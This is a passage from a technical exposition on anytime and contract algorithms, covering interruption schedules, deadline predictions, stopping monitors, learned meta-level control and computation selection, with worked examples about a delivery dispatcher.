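Running an algorithm for a quarter of the time usually gives a result more than a quarter as good. Suppose quality follows the curve Q(t) = 1 − e^(−t), with time in suitable units. If the worst case occurs at time 8, the user gets the result of a run of length 2, with a quality of 0.865 instead of almost 1. If it occurs at time 2, she gets the result of a run of length 0.5, with a quality of 0.39 instead of 0.865. Both runs have a quarter of the available time, but the second loses more than three times as much quality. On this curve the loss peaks at about 0.47, a little before time 2, and then shrinks.

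If returns diminish from the start, a quarter of the time always gives at least a quarter of the quality. Otherwise, this isn't guaranteed. Suppose the thorough planner needs ten minutes to find any workable plan, and the driver is ready after thirty. A single thirty-minute run would have found one. The doubling schedule has no workable plan at that point, because its finished runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes were all too short and its 16-minute run needs one more minute.

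The dollar loss depends heavily on when the dispatcher happens to stop. In the fitted profile, a run of t minutes saves 20(1 − e^(−0.6t)) dollars, and each minute of waiting costs $2. If she orders a single three-minute run, she nets $10.69. If the planner uses doubling runs and she stops it at minute three, just after the two-minute run has finished, she nets $7.98. If she stops it one second earlier, she gets the one-minute result and nets $3.06. A display showing when the next result is due would be worth having.

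### Several processors and several problems

With more than one processor, the program can work on several runs at once. Bernstein and colleagues assign runs to m processors in turn, each run longer than the last by a factor of (m + 1)^(1/m), and prove that the resulting acceleration ratio is the best possible:

(m + 1)^((m+1)/m) / m

For one processor this is 2², or 4, as before. Two processors give 2.60, four give 1.87 and ten give 1.40. With two processors, the first does runs of 1, 3 and 9 minutes and the second does runs of about 1.7, 5.2 and 15.6. Just before the 9-minute run ends, at minute 13, the 5.2-minute result has been available for six minutes, so a user who interrupts then loses less than with one processor.

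The ratio approaches 1 as the number of processors grows, and the paper concludes that the distinction between contract and interruptible algorithms then matters less. This conclusion depends on comparing against a single contract run on one processor. If the contract algorithm could spread its work over ten processors, that run would be faster too, and a fair comparison would be less favorable to the interruptible algorithm. The paper lists such parallel contract algorithms as future work.

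If the firm has six vans, each with its own tour, the program has several problems to work on and doesn't know which tour someone will ask for first. Bernstein, Finkelstein and Zilberstein (2003), in *Contract Algorithms and Robots on Rays*, found a schedule for any number of problems and processors, and showed that it is optimal among schedules that follow a strict rotation. López-Ortiz and colleagues later proved that abandoning the rotation wouldn't help. With n problems and m processors, the best ratio is

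(n/m) · ((m + n)/n)^((m+n)/m)

With one problem, this reduces to the previous formula. For six problems on one processor, it gives 17.7. The figure is this high partly because the comparison is with someone who knows both when the request will come and which van it will be for, and who can therefore spend all the time on that van.

A dispatcher who needs all six tours at once could give each only a sixth of the time, even if she knew the deadline. Compared with that, the schedule loses a factor of 17.7/6, or about 2.9. This is better than the factor of 4 for a single tour, because only one of the six tours has an unfinished run at any moment. So most of the 17.7 comes from not knowing which tour the user wants, and the user could often remove that part by saying which one.

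The same mathematics describes a robot in the middle of a long corridor, looking for an object that could lie in either direction. The robot goes a short way in one direction, returns, goes further in the other, and so on. The distance of each trip corresponds to the length of a run. In both problems, an attempt that falls short is wasted, and nobody knows in advance how long an attempt needs to be. An acceleration ratio of r becomes a search ratio of 1 + 2r, so a robot using the best strategy walks at most 9 times as far as one that knew where the object was.

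### Soft deadlines and known odds

The factor of four assumes a hard interrupt, after which the system must answer immediately. After a soft interrupt, the system must finish sooner than planned but still has some time. Researchers have studied soft interrupts with a grace period for completing the current run. How much this helps depends on how long the user will wait.

In the extreme case, the dispatcher always lets the current run finish. With doubling, the ratio then never exceeds 2. A result that arrives at minute 15, for example, comes from an 8-minute run. But if she presses stop just after minute 7, she has to wait another eight minutes, which is longer than she has already waited. Tripling the runs would lower the ratio to 1.5, but the extra wait could be about twice the time she has already waited. Neither schedule is much use when a driver is putting his coat on, though both might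 be fine for an overnight planning job.

If the firm knows the odds of different stopping times from records of when drivers are ready, and also knows the planner's performance profile, the program can choose run lengths that give the best result on average. Zilberstein and colleagues treat this as a sequence of decisions under uncertainty, in which the program finishes a run and then picks the length of the next one, given that it hasn't been stopped yet.

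Suppose drivers are ready after either 4 or 12 minutes, with equal probability. A 4-minute run followed by an 8-minute run would finish at those times. On the fitted curve, these runs achieve 95% of the full saving on average, while runs that start at one minute and double in length achieve 80%. But a driver who turns up after 3 minutes and 50 seconds gets no plan. A schedule built on the odds does well on average if the odds are right, but it has no worst-case guarantee. Most recent work tries to use such knowledge without giving up the guarantee.

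### What a rough estimate of the deadline buys

The dispatcher usually has some idea of when the driver will be ready. In *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*, Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020) asked how much the program can gain from an estimate that might be wrong. They judge a schedule by its consistency, which is its ratio when the estimate is exactly right, and its robustness, which is its worst ratio when the estimate may be arbitrarily wrong.

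In their method, the program keeps the runs growing by a constant factor but scales them so that one ends exactly at the predicted time. If the dispatcher expects the driver in twelve minutes, the program plans a six-minute run for minutes 6 to 12, a three-minute run before it, a run of a minute and a half before that, and so on. If the estimate is correct, the program has a six-minute result after twelve minutes, a ratio of 2. Because the runs still double, the ratio never exceeds 4, even if the estimate is wrong.

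Faster growth lets the dispatcher gain more from a good estimate but also lose more from a bad one. The table follows from the formulas in the paper, which proves that no schedule gives a better trade-off.

| Each run is longer by a factor of | Ratio if the estimate is exactly right | Worst ratio if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 11.11 |

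An ordinary contract is at the far end of this table. Its ratio is 1 if the user keeps to the agreed time, but it may give no result if she doesn't. Tripling instead of doubling looks worthwhile for anyone who trusts her estimate, because the ratio falls by a quarter when she is right and the worst case rises by an eighth.

However, if the driver arrives even one second before minute twelve, the six-minute run is unfinished, the dispatcher gets the three-minute result, and the ratio is back at almost 4. Angelopoulos and Kamali therefore add a buffer by ending the important run somewhat before the predicted time. Suppose the dispatcher trusts her estimate to within 10%. The program then schedules a 5.4-minute run to end after 10.8 minutes, the early end of that range. If the driver arrives at minute twelve, the ratio is 2.22. If he arrives 10% late, it is 2.44, the worst ratio possible within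 the range.

In general, with doubling runs and an error of at most H in either direction, the ratio stays below

2(1 + H)/(1 − H)

as long as this is less than 4. An error of up to 20% gives 3, and an error of up to a third gives 4, which the dispatcher could have had without any estimate. For errors up to about 10%, the authors prove that no schedule with a worst case of 4 can guarantee a better ratio over the whole range. They also simulated random errors of up to 10%. A buffer of that size gave an average ratio of about 2.23, against 2.41 for a buffer of 5% and 2.85 for one of 30%. Too large a buffer was therefore worse than one half the right size.

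People may find it easier to answer questions than to name a time, and the same paper also covers estimates given as yes-or-no answers. One correct answer can reduce the ratio from 4 to 2.83, two to 2.38 and three to 2.18, while the worst case stays at 4. These gains depend on asking particular questions. With one question, the program chooses between two doubling schedules according to which will have finished a run more recently when the stop comes. It would have to ask whether the stop will fall between minutes 8 and 11.3, or between 16 and 22.6, or in any of the other intervals in that pattern. People don't think about a driver's arrival this way. But if the dispatcher already knows that he'll take between 8 and 16 minutes, the question becomes whether he'll be ready before or after minute 11.3, and she may well have an opinion about that.

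In the version that makes the best use of the answers, a single wrong answer can raise the ratio back to 4. A more cautious version asks more questions than it strictly needs. If it asks ten questions and at most one answer is wrong, its ratio is at most 2.46.

### Several possible times, or a spread of them

An honest estimate of the deadline is often less definite than a single time. In *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024) study estimates given as either a list of possible times or a probability distribution over times. They require every schedule to guarantee a worst case of 4. Only doubling schedules have that guarantee, so an estimate can change only the scale, which determines when the runs end.

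Suppose the driver will come after either eight or twelve minutes. If a run ends at minute 8, it has lasted four minutes, and its result is still the latest at minute 12, for a ratio of 3. If a run ends at minute 12, the latest result at minute 8 comes from a three-minute run, for a ratio of 2.67. The program should therefore schedule a run to end at minute 12. For any list of k possible times, the best schedule achieves a ratio of at most 2^(2−1/k), whichever time occurs. This is 2 for one time, 2.83 for two and 3.17 for three. Each added time makes the list less useful, and a long list can be almost worthless.

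When the stopping time follows a known probability distribution, the ratio is the average stopping time divided by the average length of the longest finished run. For every distribution, some doubling schedule achieves a ratio of at most 4 ln 2, or about 2.77, and for some distributions no schedule does better. Not all of the drop from 4 to 2.77 is due to the estimate, because 4 is a worst case and 2.77 is an average. Under one of the least favourable distributions, the stop comes between some time D and 2D, say between ten and twenty minutes, with earlier times more likely. All doubling schedules do equally well under this distribution, so using the dispatcher's estimate to choose among them would not improve the average result.

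More concentrated distributions of stopping times help. In simulations where stopping times had a standard deviation of 5% around the expected time and the program chose the best of four doubling schedules, the ratio was about 2.51.

They also show that a tiny error can worsen the ratio of a schedule tuned to a single time from 2 to nearly 4. With the spread-out distribution just described, performance worsens only gradually as the true distribution moves away from the predicted one. This is reassuring for a dispatcher who gives a wide range, but the proof covers only that one family of distributions. If she puts nearly all the probability on a single minute, her schedule is again vulnerable to tiny errors.

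Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, look for better ways to choose among doubling schedules, all of which keep the worst-case ratio at 4. One method minimizes the average gap between a schedule's ratio and the ideal value of 2 over the range of possible errors, giving more weight to small errors if the user thinks them more likely. Another lets the user specify how much she dislikes risk. For example, she can ask for the schedule that does best on average in the worst half of cases.

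In simulations, the stop could fall anywhere within 20% of the predicted time. Finishing a run exactly at the prediction gave an average ratio of nearly 3. Finishing at the earliest possible time gave 2.50, and minimizing the average gap gave 2.41. When the range was widened to a third on either side, finishing at the earliest possible time gave 3.00, slightly worse than finishing exactly at the prediction. Minimizing the average gap gave 2.63. A dispatcher with a vague estimate should therefore want the important run to finish somewhat early, but not early enough to be ready for every possible arrival.

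These refinements bring a modest improvement, again in computing time. With the 20% range, the best schedules in the test completed runs that were about 5% longer on average than those of the fully cautious schedule. On a curve with diminishing returns, the driver might not notice the difference. Having an estimate at all helps more, since one accurate to within 10% reduces the worst likely ratio from 4 to below 2.5.

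### The stopping time as a given

All of these theorems take the stopping time as given. An imaginary opponent picks the worst possible time, or the time follows a distribution, or it falls near a prediction. The acceleration ratio compares two ways of computing up to that time and does not measure how well the user chooses it.

If the dispatcher orders a single six-minute run of the thorough planner and collects the result on time, the ratio is 1, the best possible, and on the fitted curve she nets $7.45. If she instead orders a series of runs, each twice as long as the last, and stops at minute three, the ratio is 1.5 and she nets $7.98. With a single ten-minute run, the ratio is again 1 and the tour is close to the best the planner can find, but after paying for the wait she is five cents worse off than if she had never run the planner.

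## Simulations of preset budgets against run-time monitors

The theorems about repeated runs don't determine how the dispatcher should choose her stopping time. She can fix it before the run and keep to it, or someone can watch the run and keep revising it. Svegliato and colleagues call the first approach fixed allocation and the second monitoring. A preset budget leaves the decision entirely to her, because no program can change it, but it can't be adjusted using information from the run.

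### When watching gains nothing

According to Zilberstein's 1996 survey, a preset budget is optimal if the planner's performance profile is deterministic and the user can predict how the utility of a result will change over time. She could then work out the planner's progress before starting it, so monitoring the run would give her no reason to change the budget.

If the planner's progress is uncertain, some preset time is still the best one. Hansen and Zilberstein define it as

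t* = the t that maximizes Σᵢ Pr(qᵢ | t) U(qᵢ, t)

For each possible time t, this calculation multiplies the utility of each quality level by that level's probability and adds the results, so it uses the whole distribution of qualities, not just the average. Greenwald and Zilberstein (2003), in *Resource-bounded and Time-critical Reasoning*, compare travel plans that have the same expected length but different chances of arriving before a hard deadline, a difference that matters if being late has serious consequences.

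For monitoring, the survey gives the condition already described for the one-step rule: returns must diminish, and the penalty for time must grow at a constant or increasing rate. In Hansen and Zilberstein's proof, continuing is right if the next step's gain exceeds its time penalty. If it doesn't, only a later step whose gain exceeds its penalty could justify continuing. But every later step gains no more than this one and carries at least as large a penalty, so no such step exists.

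A constant price of $2 a minute satisfies the condition on cost, but a price that falls later does not. Suppose the driver will miss a delivery slot if he leaves after minute five, and after that another ten minutes make little difference. At minute five the next step may not be worth its cost, but once he has missed the slot, the planner might as well keep computing.

### Easy rounds and hard rounds

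To see what a preset budget can cost, suppose that the planner improves at different rates on different days. On a day with rate λ, the utility after t minutes is

1 − e^(−λt) − 0.1t

Savings and costs are given as shares of the full saving. If the full saving is $20, waiting costs $2 a minute, as in the earlier examples. Easy rounds (λ = 2) and hard rounds (λ = 0.5) are equally common.

The best time to stop is when the rate of improvement, λe^(−λt), has fallen to 0.1. That takes 1.50 minutes on an easy round, for a utility of 0.800, and 3.22 minutes on a hard one, for a utility of 0.478. The mean utility is 0.639. If the dispatcher has to set the same limit every day, her best choice is about 2.13 minutes. That is too long for easy rounds and too short for hard ones, and the mean utility falls to 0.608. Telling the two kinds of round apart therefore raises the mean utility by about 5%,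 which is worth 63 cents a round.

The next table varies the difference between the two rates.

| λ on easy and hard rounds | Best times (minutes) | Best single time | Utility if told apart | Utility with single time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 0.67 | 1.81 and 2.85 | 2.25 | 0.659 | 0.646 | 2.0% |
| 2 and 0.5 | 1.50 and 3.22 | 2.13 | 0.639 | 0.608 | 5.2% |
| 4 and 0.25 | 0.92 and 3.67 | 1.32 | 0.558 | 0.506 | 10.3% |
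| 8 and 0.125 | 0.55 and 1.79 | 0.57 | 0.477 | 0.472 | 1.0% |

As the spread widens, telling easy rounds from hard ones becomes more valuable at first, but in the last row it has almost no value. The planner is so slow on the hard rounds there that even the best stopping time nets only 2% of the full saving, so the dispatcher can set her limit for the easy rounds and lose almost nothing on the hard ones.

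Setting the limit badly does much more harm than failing to revise it. With rates of 2 and 0.5, a limit of two and a half minutes still gives 0.603, but one minute gives 0.529 and five minutes gives 0.459. A dispatcher who habitually sets one minute would gain more than twice as much by switching to 2.13 minutes as she would then gain by learning to tell the rounds apart.

She could also get the remaining 5% without watching continuously. After half a minute, the planner has found 63% of the saving on an easy round and 22% on a hard one. Both of the best stopping times come later than that, so a single look is enough to choose between them, provided that the plan's quality is recognizable.

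These curves are smooth, which favours preset budgets. But with the all-or-nothing planner described earlier, stopping at the moment of success was worth $16, 39% more than the $11.50 from the best preset time. The rate of success was the same in every run, but the moment varied widely and anyone watching could see it.

### Looking more than one step ahead

The one-step rule is unreliable when a planner stalls and then improves, so a monitor needs to consider all later chances to stop. *Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines* (Hansen and Cohen, 1992) does this by using dynamic programming to derive an optimal monitoring rule from a model of how long a task takes, what it costs to run and what meeting the deadline is worth.

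Hansen and Zilberstein turned to anytime algorithms in *Monitoring the Progress of Anytime Problem-Solving* (1996). Their monitor takes account of how much the algorithm's performance varies, how the utility of a result changes with time, how well the monitor can estimate the current quality, and what monitoring costs. In 2001 they set out the calculation in full. If checking is free, the value of being at quality qᵢ at time t is

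V(qᵢ, t) = max { U(qᵢ, t), Σⱼ Pr(qⱼ | qᵢ, Δt) V(qⱼ, t + Δt) }

The first term is the utility of stopping now. The second is the expected value of running for one more time step and then deciding again, which the monitor computes from the dynamic profile. The calculation starts at the longest permitted running time, where stopping is the only option, and works backwards. It produces a table with a "stop" or "continue" entry for every combination of quality and time.

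An invented example shows how this differs from the one-step rule. The planner has a rough tour that saves $8. Its next task is to regroup the addresses, which adds only $1 to the saving but lets it then build a tour that saves $18. Each minute, it has an even chance of finishing the task it is working on. Waiting costs $2 a minute, and the van leaves at a fixed time.

| Current tour | 1 minute left | 2 minutes left | 3 minutes left | 4 minutes left |
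|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough ($8) | stop | stop | continue | continue |
| Regrouped ($9) | continue | continue | continue | continue |
| Good ($18) | stop | stop | stop | stop |

The one-step rule would always stop at the rough tour, because an even chance of gaining $1 doesn't justify spending $2. With four minutes left, the table gives an expected $8.88, against $8.00 for stopping at once. No preset time can match this, and the best one longer than zero, three minutes, nets $7.38. Continuing is worthwhile only because the monitor can stop as soon as the good tour appears, or give up if the regrouping takes too long.

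A dispatcher with this table could do as well as the program if she could see which kind of tour she had. Real tables are far larger, and the work of computing one grows with the number of time steps and with the square of the number of quality levels. At the resolution Larson and Sandholm used for vehicle routing, this takes about 590 million elementary operations. The program does them all before the run and only looks up entries during it.

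Hansen and Zilberstein prove that the table is optimal if checking carries no penalty and future progress depends only on the current quality. They then give each check a fixed penalty. Each table entry now specifies how much longer to run and whether to then check the result or stop without checking. The first entry could be "run for 2.13 minutes and stop without checking", so a preset budget is a special case of this kind of policy.

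This version matters more for people than for programs. In the example with easy and hard rounds, a look after half a minute is worth 63 cents. If interrupting her other work costs the dispatcher 40 cents, she should look once. If it costs her a dollar, she should set the best single limit and not look at all. A program usually loses almost nothing by checking, so it can benefit from checks that would waste a person's time.

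### Monitors tested against one another

Svegliato and colleagues tested two of Hansen and Zilberstein's monitors, a one-step version and a far-sighted one, against two of their own that need no performance profile. Every tenth of a second, the new monitors record the quality of the current result, fit a curve to all the qualities recorded so far in the run, and extend it to predict the quality of later results. The one-step version stops if the predicted utility a tenth of a second later is no higher than the current utility. The far-sighted version stops only if the predicted utility never rises above the current utility.

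The main test used a tour-improving algorithm, the Lin-Kernighan heuristic, on problems with 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 cities. Each result is an average over 50 problems, and the table shows the lowest and highest averages among the five sizes.

| Monitor | Utility lost, compared with the optimum |
|---|---|
| Far-sighted, predicting from the current run | 1.1–1.6% |
| Far-sighted, using a profile and policy table | 1.8–3.7% |
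| One-step, predicting from the current run | 14.3–37.4% |
| One-step, using a profile | 33.8–57.5% |

How far ahead a monitor predicted mattered much more than the source of its predictions. Svegliato and colleagues attribute the one-step monitors' losses to stalls. Errors in the fitted curve may also have contributed in their own one-step monitor, which compares the predicted next quality with the actual current quality. If the planner would gain 0.002 in the next tenth of a second but the curve underestimates quality by 0.005, the monitor predicts a decline and stops the planner. A one-step monitor that checked less often might have done considerably better.

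The monitor that fits a curve to the current run outperformed the one with a proof of optimality. The proof assumes that the profile describes the algorithm exactly, but a profile averages over many problems. A curve fitted to the current run can follow an unusual problem. The largest error on the fitted curve was up to 21% at the start of a run and fell to less than 7% by the end.

The table compares monitors only with one another, not with a person or a preset time. Svegliato and colleagues don't test their claim that monitoring has proven better than fixed allocation because it copes better with variation. A poor monitor could easily be worse than a sensible limit. In the example with easy and hard rounds, even a careless limit of five minutes loses only 28% of the best possible utility, less than the one-step monitors lost on some of the tours. These figures come from different problems,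 so the comparison is rough.

The experimenters also chose how heavily to penalize waiting. They used a utility of αq − e^(βt), where α sets the value of quality and β sets how quickly the penalty for waiting grows, and they avoided values that would make it best to stop immediately or run to the end. Those values would leave little to measure in a test of monitors, but excluding them means that the losses describe cases in which stopping at the right time matters. A planner that takes two seconds would work well enough with any of these monitors, or with none, if the driver is an hour away.

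A second experiment fits the theory well. A simulated mobile robot planned paths around obstacles with an algorithm that had steadily diminishing returns, so the theory predicts that the one-step rule will work. With predictions from the current run, the one-step rule scored between 84.6 and 86.7 on three maps, and the far-sighted version scored between 86.7 and 88.4. The far-sighted monitor with a profile scored between 56.0 and 79.1. On this task, fitting predictions to the current run improved scores much more than looking further ahead did.

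### Learning when to stop

The 2020 follow-up by Svegliato, Sharma and Zilberstein, *A Model-Free Approach to Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms*, replaces the profile and the fitted curve with reinforcement learning, in which the monitor learns by trial and error. At each check it can stop or continue. If it continues, its reward is the change in utility since the last check, so the rewards from a whole run add up to the utility of the final result. Over thousands of runs, it learns which choice tends to bring more reward at each combination of quality and time.

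The three authors say they know of no earlier method of this kind. Hansen and Cohen came close in 1992 by showing that a program without a model could use experience to learn the monitoring rule for a task with a deadline.

The simulations compared the learning monitors, trained on 5,000 random problems, with Hansen and Zilberstein's far-sighted monitor, which used a profile made from 2,000 problems. The figures below are ranges of average loss, with each average taken over 100 problems.

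| Task | Profile and policy table | Learned, stored as a table | Learned, stored as a smooth function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tours of 40 to 90 cities | 9.0–15.3% | 8.6–26.4% | 2.3–6.8% |
| Workshop schedules | 2.5–5.5% | 14.4–18.3% | 1.4–2.8% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 4.3–7.1% | 3.4–4.4% | 0.4–1.2% |
| Robot paths | 10.6–12.0% | 3.6–6.7% | 2.3–3.4% |

Monitors that stored what they had learned as a smooth function outperformed planning with a profile on every task. Those that used a table did worse than the profile on nearly all the tours and on every scheduling problem, where they lost at least three times as much. Svegliato and colleagues' conclusion that learning outperforms planning with a profile on every task is therefore true only of the monitors that used a smooth function. Most of the difference is probably because a monitor with a table has to learn each combination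 of quality and time separately, whereas one with a smooth function also applies what it has learned to similar cases.

The profile-based monitor lost between 9% and 15% on tours in this study, but only between 2% and 4% in the 2018 study, which used the same tour-improving algorithm and the same form of utility function. Each team chose its own values of α and β, and different choices could explain much of the gap. The 2018 study's curve-fitting monitor lost less on tours than any of the learned monitors, but its test may have been easier, and the later study did not include it. So the results don't establish whether the learned monitors are better than the curve-fitting one.

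Training could be a problem for a small firm, because six vans making one tour each per day would take more than two years to produce 5,000 problems. The firm could generate artificial problems instead, but the monitor might then learn the wrong distribution. When the size of the tours changed, the smooth-function monitors needed fewer than 1,000 problems to adapt, which is still up to five and a half months of real rounds. The monitor also begins with a random policy and initially makes one choice in ten at random, so some vans would leave with a worse tour while it explored.

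### Handing the decision to a monitor

Someone has to supply a utility function for each of these monitors. If the dispatcher enters how much waiting lowers a plan's value and a program then stops the planner, it isn't obvious whether she is still the one deciding how long to compute.

Greenwald and Zilberstein discuss the related idea of *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for searching until one finds an option that meets an aspiration level. They list three ways to set that level: the system's designer fixes it, the system works it out while running, or the system learns it. Their list leaves out the user, who could also set it. In the example with easy and hard rounds, she could tell the monitor to stop once the planner has found 87.5% of the saving. This is the best single target, with a mean utility of 0.615, slightly more than the 0.608 of the best time limit.

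A price per minute works better than either. With the correct price, the monitor stops at 95% of the saving on easy rounds and 80% on hard ones, and the mean utility is 0.639, the best possible. The next table shows the results when the true price is $2 but she enters a different one.

| Price entered per minute | Stops easy rounds at | Stops hard rounds at | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 2.19 min | 5.99 min | 0.560 |
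| $1 | 1.84 min | 4.61 min | 0.615 |
| $2 (correct) | 1.50 min | 3.22 min | 0.639 |
| $4 | 1.15 min | 1.83 min | 0.601 |
| $8 | 0.80 min | 0.45 min | 0.437 |

The user can set the price at half or twice its true value without losing much. A preset time chosen using either wrong price would yield 0.574, so the monitor would still do better. At four times the true price, the monitor stops almost immediately on hard rounds.

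A more serious problem is that the cost of waiting changes from day to day. Suppose the planner always follows the fitted curve with λ = 0.6, so watching it run provides no new information. Waiting costs $1 a minute when the driver has paperwork to finish and $4 when he is standing at the door, and both are equally common. A dispatcher who knows which case applies can stop after 4.14 minutes in the first and 1.83 in the second, netting $10.10 on average. A monitor that uses only the average cost of $2.50 a minute stops after 2.61 minutes and nets $9.30. The dispatcher's knowledge of the driver therefore adds nearly 9%, more than the 5% gained by telling easy rounds from hard ones.

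The tests in both studies by Svegliato and colleagues exclude this case because they assume that only the algorithm's performance is uncertain. Hansen and Zilberstein extend their method to monitors that also observe the surroundings. A sensor at the loading bay could then report the driver's arrival, but someone would still have to decide what a minute of his time is worth.

The cost of time can also affect safety as well as the length of the wait. Svegliato and colleagues ran their far-sighted monitor on a real robot with the same start and goal under four different costs of time, and measured the quality of a path by the probability of hitting an obstacle. The robot drove dangerously through a group of boxes when the cost of time was high and went around them when it was low. So anyone who enters a cost of time for this robot is also choosing a risk of collision, perhaps without realizing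 it. To choose β in the utility function, a user also has to know how quickly the cost of waiting doubles, and few people could say that for their own work.

With a monitor, the user therefore still decides what matters and how much, but no longer decides how long each run lasts. How much control she loses depends partly on the type of monitor. She can read a policy table, at least a small one, and approve it in advance for all runs. A learned policy that changes from one run to the next is much harder to approve this way.

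The dispatcher can also combine a monitor with her own time limit, so that the monitor can stop the planner early but never let it run past the limit. With rates of 2 and 0.5 and the correct price, a limit of 2.13 minutes gives a mean utility of 0.621, which recovers 44% of the difference between the best preset time and perfect stopping. A limit of three minutes recovers 98%. The monitor shortens the easy rounds, and the hard ones stop only slightly too soon. She never waits longer than she agreed to, but the program could still stop too early, so she also needs to be able to resume the run.

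## Experiments on choosing and dividing computation inside a fixed total

Suppose the dispatcher allows four minutes of computing and no monitor can change that. The planner still chooses which computations to run and how to divide the time among them, and experiments have measured how much a program gains by doing this well.

### Choosing the next computation

A* is a standard method for finding the shortest route through a road network. It keeps a list of partial routes and repeatedly extends the one with the lowest score

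f = g + w·h

Weighted A* extends the partial route with the lowest g + w × h, where g is the distance covered so far, h is an estimate of the distance left, and w is a weight. With w = 1, the first route it completes is the shortest, provided h never overestimates, but finding it can take a long time. Suppose one partial route has covered 10 kilometres with an estimated 20 left, and another has covered 22 with an estimated 9 left. With a weight of 1 they score 30 and 31, so A* extends the first. With a weight of 2 they score 50 and 40, so it extends the second. A larger weight favours routes that look nearly finished, so the search usually completes one sooner. Anytime weighted A* then keeps searching for a better route, dropping any partial route that can't beat the best complete one.

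In *Anytime Heuristic Search*, Thayer and Ruml (2010) compared three ways to continue a search after it finds its first route, giving every search 300 seconds. The search can carry on with the same weight, restart with a smaller one, or reduce the weight and keep its earlier work, which they call repairing. They scored each method by the area under its curve of quality against time. Dividing that area by 300 gives the average quality a user would get by interrupting at a random moment. On one set of grid maps, the average was 0.88 for carrying on, 0.96 for restarting and 0.995 for repairing. For a related search whose weight shrinks as a route nears its goal, it was 0.04 for carrying on and 0.99 for repairing.

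Programs that play Go choose among simulated games instead of partial routes. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program plays out thousands of games from the current position and then usually makes the move it has simulated most often. A widely used rule called UCT decides which move to simulate next by adding a bonus to each move's average result. In one version, the score is

average result + √(ln N / 2n)

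where N is the number of simulations so far and n is the number that began with this move. After 100 simulations, a move with 80 of them and an average of 0.55 scores 0.72, while a move with 20 and an average of 0.45 scores 0.79. The next simulation goes to the second move, because the program knows less about it.

In the purely theoretical paper *Search as Computation Allocation*, Tuisov (2026) derives both rules as approximations to the value of computation. Under a fixed budget, a computation has value only if it can improve the final decision. Suppose the best delivery plan so far saves $10, and the program has time to check one of three alternatives. Plan A will save either $4 or $14, plan B either $0 or $11, and plan C either $1 or $9, each with even odds. Checking A is worth $2, because half the time it adds $4. Checking B is worth 50 cents. Checking C is worth nothing, because C cannot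 beat the current plan. All three checks yield the same amount of information, so a rule that maximized information would rank them equally. Tuisov proves that such a rule can capture an arbitrarily small share of the available value.

UCT comes from the mathematics of slot machines, where every trial costs money and it makes sense to avoid machines that seem to pay badly. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) object in *Selecting Computations* that simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so UCT neglects moves that look poor but might not be. They compared UCB1, the slot-machine rule behind UCT, with rules based on the value of information. Each problem had 25 options with unknown success rates and a fixed budget of between 200 and 2,000 samples. Averaged over 10,000 problems, UCB1 always did considerably worse. In a separate test, each sample carried a penalty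 and the program could stop at any time. UCB1 did worse than their best method even with a good stopping rule, so its choice of samples was also part of the problem.

They then changed how the Go program Pachi selected simulations for its immediate move, and kept UCT deeper in the tree. On a 9×9 board with 10,000 simulations per move, the new version won 64% of its games against the original. This result overstates the effect of selection, because the new version also ended some searches early by its own rule and saved the unused simulations for later moves.

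UCB1 is an informed rule, so these experiments don't show how much either rule gains over spreading samples evenly. They also don't show whether a more generous limit would make selection less important. *Monte Carlo Permutation Search* (2025) gives some evidence on the second question by testing a new selection rule at Go against an older one, GRAVE, with equal thinking time. On a 5×5 board, the new rule won 55% of games at a quarter of a second per move and 50% at two seconds. On a 13×13 board, its win rate rose from 58% to 64%. Given enough time, both rules find good moves on a small board. On the larger board, the new rule used the extra time to look further ahead, while GRAVE seemed to use it on shallow alternatives.

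### Tuning a planner while it runs

*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013) describes a single rule for selection and stopping, which is to take the step with the highest expected value and stop when that value turns negative. A user with a stop button makes the stopping decision herself. We need an experiment that measures selection and stopping separately to find out what she gives up by doing so.

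*Tuning the Hyperparameters of Anytime Planning*, by Bhatia, Svegliato and colleagues, comes close to such an experiment. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network that adjusts the weight of anytime weighted A* during the search. The network checks the search twenty times before a one-second deadline, and each time it can raise or lower the weight by one step among six values from 1 to 5. One version only tunes the weight and always runs to the deadline, while the other can also stop early. The comparison methods, which either keep the weight fixed or lower it after each solution, always run to the deadline.

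The experiments covered four kinds of problem, with 1,000 test cases each. The version that only tunes beat the best comparison method on two kinds of sliding-tile puzzle and roughly matched it on delivery-style tours and grid maps. The best comparison method differed from problem to problem, so even matching it saves someone the work of finding the right setting. The version that could also stop did better than the tuning-only version on all four.

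The paper plots these results instead of giving averages, but the utility function limits how much stopping could have added. An optimal solution has a utility of 1, and waiting the full second subtracts 0.25. For a given sequence of weights, a longer search never returns a worse solution, so stopping early can gain at most the time penalty it avoids. This limit is 0.13 for a search that stops halfway, and always less than 0.25. On the ordinary sliding-tile puzzle, tuning alone matched the best of the methods that run to the deadline in about 850 of 1,000 cases. Adding stopping raised this to about 900.

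Their second experiment used RRT*, a motion planner that grows a tree of possible paths by picking random points on a map. Every run had 1,000 samples, with no penalty for time used before that limit, so there was nothing to gain by stopping early. The standard version draws points from the whole map. The network could move an area of focus around the map and change how far the tree grew at each step. Average quality was 0.73 with this tuning, against 0.62 and 0.59 for two standard versions with different step lengths. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing informed selection with uniform selection. A run that finds no path counts as zero, so some of the improvement may come from finding a path at all rather than from finding shorter ones.

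A user can have this gain and still choose when to stop, but she may have to tell the planner her limit in advance. Bhatia and colleagues illustrate this with two runs of weighted A* on the same problem, where a weight of 2 gives the better solution at an early deadline and a weight of 1.5 does at a later one. With RRT*, the tuned version was reliably as good as the standard ones only after about 450 samples, so a user who stops it without notice may get a worse solution than a standard version would give.

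### Splitting a total between two tasks

Russell and Zilberstein's 1991 work on combining anytime algorithms includes a system with two modules, one that produces a diagnosis and one that uses it to choose a therapy. The user sets a total time, and the system splits it between the modules according to their performance profiles. The right split depends on the total, and a user who stops the system during the diagnosis gets no therapy recommendation. The combined system is therefore a contract algorithm, even if both modules are interruptible.

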